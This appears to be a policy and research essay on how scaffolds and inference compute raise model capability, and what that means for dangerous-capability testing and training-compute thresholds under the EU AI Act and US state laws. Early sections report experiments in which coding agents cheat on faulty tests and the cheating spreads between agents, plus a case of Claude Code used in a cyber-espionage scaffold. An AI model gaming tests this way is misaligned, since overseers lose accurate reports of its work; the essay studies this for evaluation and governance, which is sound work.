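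Small details of the scaffold affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

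In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat, 34% went on to cheat. A rejected program still contains a working method that other agents can copy. Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the scaffold had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the scaffold had accepted it.

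The cheating could also continue into a later task. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, against 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A scaffold that regularly starts agents with a clean transcript may therefore prevent much of the carry-over, but the agents would lose any useful details in the old transcript.

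Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater, and the scaffold did not label any work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

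The results also depended on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, also cheated more after seeing one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These are too few models to show that weaker ones are more easily influenced. The ranking may also change with the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

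The setting favoured cheating, because honest work could never pass the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Real projects have faulty tests too, but nobody knows how often a first cheat arises in them. Cheating can distort measurements of both capability and risk. A scaffold that retries until the tests pass will accept a cheat as a success, so some of its apparent gain in capability may come from misconduct.

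### Recorded incidents

In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code and used it for cyber-espionage. Goemans and colleagues cite the campaign as an example of how attackers can build a model into a larger hostile system.

The campaign fits the view that complex scaffolds help stronger models more, since the group used a leading company's model instead of a weaker one it could have run on its own computers. But the group may have preferred a convenient product, and we can't tell from one case what the same scaffold would have achieved with a weaker model.

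Agents have also misbehaved without an attacker in less controlled settings than Vaid's. In a case study that Vaid cites, Paglieri and colleagues (2026) observed cheating emerge in a group of autonomous research agents. Some agents reported it to the others but had no way to stop it. Vaid's results suggest that such reports fail partly because a warning has much less effect once the system has accepted the cheat.

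Neither case shows how often such incidents happen, which would require knowing how many similar agents ran without incident and how many attacks failed or escaped notice. There is also no baseline, because nobody can rerun a real attack with the same people and targets but no scaffold. Even a detailed account of an incident can't show how much the model, the scaffold and the people directing them each contributed.

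Uneven reporting also makes it hard to tell how often weaker models are used in attacks. A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious activity in its customers' accounts. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware leaves the developer no such record and doesn't have to get past a hosted service's safeguards. A small number of public cases involving cheap or open-weight models would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

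## What this means for evaluating a bare model

An attacker can use any setup available to them, including no scaffold, so a bare model's score is a lower bound on the best score the attacker could get with it. Adding more setups to choose from can raise that best score but never lower it, so a low bare score can't show that a model is incapable of something. The lower bound is itself uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of tasks. For example, a score of 30% on 100 tasks is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 39%.

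Failure modes don't follow this rule. A model may behave better or worse in the setup a company deploys than it did without a scaffold. In Gringras's experiment, the same map-reduce scaffold made Llama 4 resist flattery more often and Opus 4.6 less often. A test of the bare model's behaviour therefore describes one setting and gives neither a lower nor an upper limit for others.

Developers still use capability tests to argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, calls this an "inability" safety case. The developer chooses a test score at which misuse becomes plausible and adds no safeguards against that misuse while the model scores below it. Shah and colleagues warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer's testers. When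 they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages attackers would lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Capability testers could similarly use a better scaffold or more compute than they expect an attacker to have.

### A bare score of 30%

Suppose a bare model completes 30% of the tasks in a test of a dangerous ability, and its developer has decided to add safeguards at 60%. The developer wants to know whether a scaffold could raise the model's score to that level. A quick estimate adds Starace's gaps between scaffolds, 4 to 28 percentage points, to the bare model's 30%. This gives 34% to 58%, so the model would seem to stay below 60%, though only just at the top of the range.

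The calculation avoids more testing and uses gaps from a controlled experiment, but those gaps leave out the step from a bare model to a basic scaffold, because Starace compared scaffolds with one another. Some of the gaps, such as Haiku's 23 points on the easier questions, also come from a scaffold that hurt performance, so they don't show how much a good one would help.

The 28-point gap is the largest among five models on two sets of assistant tasks, and another model or set of tasks could show a larger one. Qian and colleagues' best scaffold added 42 points to a bare model's score, though on theory-of-mind questions that ordinary code could often answer.

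The bare score also doesn't show how much retries would help. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task, five independent attempts with a perfect verifier raise its score to 83%, but if it always solves the same 30% of tasks, the extra attempts add nothing. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from a margin taken from another benchmark.

Using a ratio instead of a fixed number of points doesn't solve the problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how nine kinds of weaker setup could together reduce a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9%, about 12% of the original. Dividing a bare score by 0.123 to reverse this would turn 30% into an impossible 244%. The individual ratios also don't cleanly measure elicitation. The one for scaffolding includes the effect of a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and six of the nine are estimates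 from loosely related comparisons.

A borrowed margin can also be too large. METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial coding products, so a developer that always added 28 points would sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily.

### Measuring the margin

A sound margin has to come from the dangerous task itself. The developer would run the same tasks in several scaffolds, including one that a specialist has built for them, and raise the token budget until the scores stop improving. The results for the 30% model might look like this (the numbers are invented):

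| Scaffold | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic loop | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| General coding product | 36% | 45% | 47% |
| Scaffold built for the task | 44% | 61% | 72% |

Scores with the first two scaffolds have nearly levelled off below 50%. A developer that tried only those would probably conclude that the model was safely under the 60% line. With the specialised scaffold, the model crosses the line at 10 million tokens and is still improving at 100 million, so even 72% is a lower bound. This concern is realistic, since with AISLE's scanner GPT-5.4 reliably found a flaw that it usually missed in a general-purpose scaffold.

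A flat curve is evidence about one model in one scaffold. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may be stuck on a step that a different scaffold would help it get past. Differences of a few points may also be noise, so with 100 tasks, a developer can't confidently tell a flat curve from a slowly rising one without repeating the runs.

A margin measured on last year's model could be too small for this year's, because the difference between scores at low and high token budgets has been growing as models improve. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the growth trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

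### Proposals and their costs

AISI proposes that evaluators report capability as a curve over compute instead of a single score. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This would help evaluators distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

The compute for such tests is often affordable. At AISI's average of about $10 per cyber attempt, running 100 tasks five times in each of three scaffolds would cost about $15,000, which is a trivial expense for a large AI company but a noticeable one for many university groups. Longer tasks cost far more. AISI estimates that work that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens, so it is developing ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. The cost of specialists who can build a good scaffold for a dangerous task may be harder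 to reduce.

Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, instead of what the model is capable of. This limits how much testers need to try. Someone with $500 and a weekend could download a published scaffold and make about 50 attempts at $10 each. A criminal group with $100,000 and six months could build its own scaffold and still pay for thousands of attempts. These cases need different tests, and a model might pass the first and fail the second.

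The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to guess who the attackers are and what they can do. The time limit is especially doubtful for an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep trying new scaffolds for years. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not be able to anticipate everything people will elicit from their models.

They also recommend retesting released models when new techniques appear. Developers could watch public leaderboards for agents, code repositories and social media for scaffolds that suddenly improve performance, then try them on dangerous tasks. If a hosted model does much better than expected, its developer can add safeguards or restrict access. The developer of an open-weight model can warn people but can't recall the copies, so testing before release matters more.

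Forecasting could reduce surprises. Goemans and colleagues consider it most promising for gains from inference compute, which follow fairly regular trends, and less promising for gains from scaffolds. A new scaffold design can produce a jump that no one could have predicted from earlier trends.

For failure modes, the most direct remedy is to test behaviour in each configuration that people use. The number of tests grows quickly, since three models, four scaffolds and five sets of tools make 60 combinations. A developer can test the main configurations of its own products but not everything that customers build. Goemans and colleagues argue that a company whose system makes a model significantly more capable is best placed to do at least some of this testing, though they say the relevant companies would be hard to identify among so many.

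### What published evaluations leave out

People who can't run their own tests often rely on academic papers, which rarely give enough detail to show how much elicitation the researchers did. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models, many of them in medicine, law, education and programming. They compared the best model in each paper with the strongest available at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks.

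Across the 12,668 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the median lag behind the frontier was 10.45 points, compared with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. For the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The papers tend to test models behind the frontier, but how far behind is uncertain.

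Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of 4,766 papers. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that could use tools gave information about tool use, and 1.18% reported every setting that applied. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a model with a low score was tested without tools or reasoning, or had both and still failed.

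An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments, so the audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change with better elicitation. It also covers ordinary academic research, not the dangerous-capability tests that developers run before release.

### What the EU Code and developers require

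The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have a strong reason to sign the Code because regulators presume that those following it comply with the Act.

The Code's standard for elicitation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires more than testing a bare model. Companies must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, and it must match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. A company that plans to sell a model as a coding agent therefore can't rely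 on a full risk assessment that tested the model only by asking it questions.

The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and improvements after the test. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, which is sensible given how much scaffold effects vary. Testers must have enough compute for long runs and reruns, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

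Companies have to update their risk reports when new tools, more inference compute or a new use materially changes what a model can do. A company that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This requirement is close to the retesting that Goemans and colleagues recommend, but it depends on the company noticing what outsiders have built.

The Code lets weaker models qualify for a lighter process. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer", and skip independent outside testing for a given risk, if the model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. But two models with the same single-attempt score would count as equals in this comparison, even if only one would improve with retries. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the company know of no difference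 between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk. However, a company that never tests the weaker model in a good scaffold may not discover such a difference.

Developers' practices are less uniform. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published methods of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models, with the Code's standard. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in cyber tests, and tests related to chemical, biological and other such weapons that counted success in any one of five attempts as a pass. These methods are better than a single short attempt, but they don't establish that the model's results had stopped improving.

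The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, including the cheaper ones, but Anthropic can assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The policy also calls for extra analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds certain new risks in an internal one. A powerful new scaffold for an existing model doesn't by itself require this analysis, so Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to address it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

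The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, recommends both proper elicitation and consistent procedures across models. These goals can conflict, because using the same scaffold for every model can put one of them at a disadvantage. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, lost 8 to 9 points in one of Liu and Han's three scaffolds. An evaluator could report each model's results both in a common scaffold and in the best scaffold found for that model.

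### When to stop testing

Critics of heavier testing can point out that someone can always imagine a better scaffold. If a developer has to rule out every possible one, no amount of testing will be enough, and the requirement amounts to a ban on releasing models. Staff who spend months on elicitation also have less time to build safeguards.

Overestimating risk can also do harm. A developer might withhold a model that defenders could have used to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. Anthropic benefits commercially from not pausing, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

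These objections are convincing against requiring developers to prove that a model is incapable. They are much weaker against a few weeks of scaffolding work on a model that scores 30% when the threshold is 60%, since a good scaffold could plausibly change the decision. Once the specialised scaffold in the invented example reaches 72%, the developer can stop testing and add the safeguards, because a higher score would not change what it has to do. A developer can also stop early if it already plans to protect the model as though the model had the dangerous ability.

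The difficult case is a model that stays below the line in every scaffold the testers try. Testers should put more effort into tasks such as software exploits, where attackers can check their own results and retry easily, than into tasks where success is hard to recognise. If the curves flatten at budgets beyond what the expected attackers could afford, releasing the model without the extra safeguards may be reasonable. The developer should then publish the scaffolds, budgets and test dates, so that others can tell when a newer scaffold has made the result out of date.

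## What this means for training-compute thresholds

The Code of Practice's testing duties apply only to companies whose models the AI Act puts in its highest-risk class, and the Act identifies most of those models by how much computation was used to train them. A training-compute threshold is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs, above which a model carries extra legal duties. A scaffold can make a model more capable without any training, so the model can become more dangerous while its training FLOP count stays the same.

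### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand access to a model for testing and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

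The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two lower thresholds. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk class mostly have duties about documentation and copyright, and open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation.

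The other threshold applies to people who modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, so it can't cross this threshold, and most fine-tuning falls far below it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set their main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

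| Rule | What the line decides | Does running a scaffold count? | Can the rule reach a model below the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, 10²⁵ | Whether the law presumes systemic risk | No | Yes, if the Commission designates it |
| EU, 10²³ | Whether a model is probably general-purpose | No | Yes, if it does a wide range of tasks well |
| EU, one-third of original compute | Whether a modifier becomes a provider | No | Possibly, because the number is only indicative |
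| California, 10²⁶ | Whether a model is a frontier model | No | No |
| New York, 10²⁶ | Whether a model is a frontier model | No | No |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the articles on systemic risk unchanged.

The EU does count inference compute in one situation, when a company uses it to generate training data. If the company has a model write 100 answers, keeps the best ten and trains on them, the compute for all 100 counts towards the total, provided the answers aren't publicly accessible. When a user's scaffold has the finished model write 100 answers and keeps the best one, the computation may be identical, but it doesn't change the model's weights and none of it counts.

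Training-compute thresholds also undercount the compute behind distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger one's outputs, because the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total. A small model can therefore gain some of a frontier model's ability and stay well below the threshold before anyone builds a scaffold for it.

### One scaffolded run, in operations

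The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a scaffold runs the model for 50 million tokens, the budget AISI used for its capture-the-flag tasks, the total is:

2 × 5.1 billion × 50 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about one 20-millionth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The estimate leaves out the work of handling a long transcript, which could make it several times larger, but the total would still be far below the threshold. A criminal group that made 1,000 such runs would still use only about one twenty-thousandth of it. So under a training-compute threshold, scaffolding this model doesn't change its legal class, however much it adds to the model's ability.

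Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't fix this, because the added number is so small. Legislators would have to convert inference into an equivalent amount of training. Ord estimates that using ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as using three to ten times the pretraining compute. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and run with ten times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be above or below the EU's threshold. Its classification would also depend on how each user ran it, which the developer can't know before release.

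### Reaching below the line

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Commission acknowledges on an explanatory page that some models below the threshold may pose such risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The Act's criteria for designation also include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

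Designation is therefore the part of the law best suited to scaffolded weaker models, but the legal standard limits it. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. Suppose a scaffold lets a small model do in 2026 what only the best models could do in 2025, such as help someone attack a hospital's network. The small model could still help with that attack, but it may not match the most advanced models of 2026. Officials could argue that its impact is equivalent, for instance because so many people use it, but that would be harder than showing that a model exceeds a compute threshold.

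Designation also comes late, because somebody first has to notice what the scaffold can do. It then puts duties only on the company that released the weights, not on the people who already have copies.

Scaffolding can also be relevant when a company asks for an exemption for a model above the compute threshold. The company has to show that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission strongly advises it to submit information such as benchmark results and expected tool use. Weak results from a model tested without scaffolding would be poor evidence of this, as they would be for any safety claim. The Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk.

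### What the critics get right

Ord argues that training-compute thresholds become much less effective when people can substitute inference for training. Sara Hooker argues more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a one-dimensional compute threshold departs from the AI Act's original aim of regulating by use rather than by technology.

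Goemans and colleagues add that rules aimed at models depend on powerful proprietary models staying ahead of open-weight ones, which are harder to safeguard. They point out that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per training token. DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which V3.2 descends, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Later training added to the total, though probably not enough to reach the threshold. So a model that was probably below the threshold could match a leading model on some tests by using modestly more tokens.

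Those benchmarks did not measure danger, however. In the cyber tests by AISI and OpenAI, weaker models stayed well behind stronger ones despite large token budgets or a specialised scaffold. The tests so far don't show that scaffolds routinely bring weaker models up to the frontier of dangerous ability. If scaffolds did, a training-compute threshold would be nearly useless, because it would miss many of the most dangerous systems.

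These findings fit better with a gradual failure of compute thresholds, in which scaffolds, better training and cheaper chips together let weaker models match earlier frontier models at a lower price. A threshold can still identify the models that first gain a new dangerous ability, but it can't confine that ability to regulated models for long. How much this matters depends on whether defenders use the time before weaker models catch up, for example to repair the software flaws that the first such model could find.

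### What the threshold is still good for

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and that more efficient algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective over time. It argues that thresholds work as a first filter because developers can estimate training compute before training starts and outsiders can check the figure. Crossing a threshold should lead to closer study, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs.

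The difference in scale between training and use supports this argument. The Commission's worked examples assume that an H100, a common AI chip, runs at half its peak speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take one chip about 640 years, so a company needs thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time, which is hard to hide and easy to plan for. The 50-million-token run would take the same chip about 17 minutes. Agents use chips much less efficiently than training does, but even a run that took a hundred times longer would finish in little more than a day. Training compute is measurable largely because training is so big, and a single dangerous run would be too small for a regulator to spot in the same way.

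The filter argument also answers much of Hooker's criticism, as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as safe. The guidelines describe training compute as an imperfect proxy and allow exceptions in both directions. The criticism applies more strongly to the laws in California and New York, because they have no equivalent of designation. California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

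Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regularly reviewing and adjusting the threshold.

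Raising the threshold makes sense if its purpose is to identify the few models at the frontier, since a threshold that every model exceeds doesn't reduce anyone's work. But a higher threshold also excludes more of the models that a good scaffold could make dangerous. The Commission could offset this by designating models more readily, or by keeping a light requirement to run a few scaffolded tests on models just below the new threshold.

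### Other places to put the duty

The hardest case for any rule is a person who downloads an open-weight model, adds a published scaffold and runs both on their own hardware. The scaffold might search for software flaws, as AISLE's does, and the person might intend to use those flaws to break into companies.

**Capability triggers** would apply duties when a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, whatever its training compute. They could catch this case before the weights are public, provided the developer tests with a scaffold at least as good as the one the attacker later uses. The AI Act defines its top class by capability, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. But the Commission has yet to turn the definition into a practical test. An internal note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work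 on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The drawback of a capability rule is the extra work for small developers whose models turn out to be harmless. A developer can count training operations in an afternoon, but eliciting a model's capabilities takes much longer. A compute line could reduce this work by exempting very small models from testing, but it would have to sit far below 10²⁵ operations to still require testing of the models AISLE used.

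**Duties on builders of systems** would fall on whoever makes a model significantly more capable. Goemans and colleagues suggest that these builders test their systems and add safeguards, especially if they work in areas like coding and cybersecurity. The duty could be narrow, because most products built on AI models add little to frontier capabilities. It would cover a company that sells a scanner. It might cover someone who publishes a scaffold's code, but that would also burden security researchers, who publish such tools for defenders. The person at home would ignore the duty.

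The EU has moved slightly in this direction. Its 2026 amendments to the AI Act give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole authority over most systems whose builder also developed the underlying model. The same officials can therefore examine a company's model and its coding agent together. That authority generally doesn't cover a scaffold that one company builds around another company's model. The Act's rules for systems also depend mainly on intended use, such as hiring or policing, and the main high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The Commission describes its thinking on how to regulate agents in general as preliminary.

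**Duties on companies** would apply to the developer as a whole instead of to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this approach in 2025, and California's revenue test is a partial version of it. Goemans and colleagues see its main advantage as making someone responsible for looking at the whole picture. Such duties could require a company to review any new scaffold that unlocks an unexpected ability, or any release with much longer reasoning, even if the model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's policy of covering all its public models in regular risk reports is similar in spirit.

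This would help with the home user only if the open-weight model came from a company big enough to be covered, and only before release. Small labs and loose groups of developers would not be covered. Goemans and colleagues also warn that heavy entry requirements could protect large companies from competition, and that internal reviews can turn into box-ticking.

**Oversight through cloud providers** tracks inference compute. Providers could check who their customers are, look for signs of misuse in the content, or watch for unusual patterns of computation. Identity checks have drawn privacy objections, and a customer who rents bare hardware can keep the content hidden. Unusual patterns may also be hard to spot, since a single 50-million-token run would look like a small job. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together, with staff examining the logs only after both a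 suspicious pattern and a warning from an automated content filter. This could catch an attacker who rents chips, particularly one running thousands of attempts, but not one who owns the hardware.

**Preparing society** is the only one of these that still works in the home user's case, because it doesn't require finding the person or controlling the model. For software, it mostly means repairing flaws before attackers find them. Defenders can use the same scaffolds to do this, often with better models. For biology, Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA and screen their customers' orders. A scaffolded model might help someone design a dangerous sequence, but they would still have to obtain the DNA.

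Preparation has gaps. Many organisations are slow to install software patches, and old equipment in hospitals or factories may never receive them. Mass persuasion may have no equivalent of a patch. Preparation also puts the burden on potential victims instead of the companies that profit from the models, which is a reason not to let it replace duties on developers.

Critics could object that these measures spread limited resources across too many unproven schemes. Goemans and colleagues concede that several of their proposals face serious legal and technical obstacles, but argue for working on them before model-level rules have clearly failed. The objection is strongest against content monitoring in the cloud, which is expensive, intrusive, and would miss people who run models at home. It is weak against testing open-weight models in good scaffolds before release, because that costs little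 compared with training a model near the threshold.
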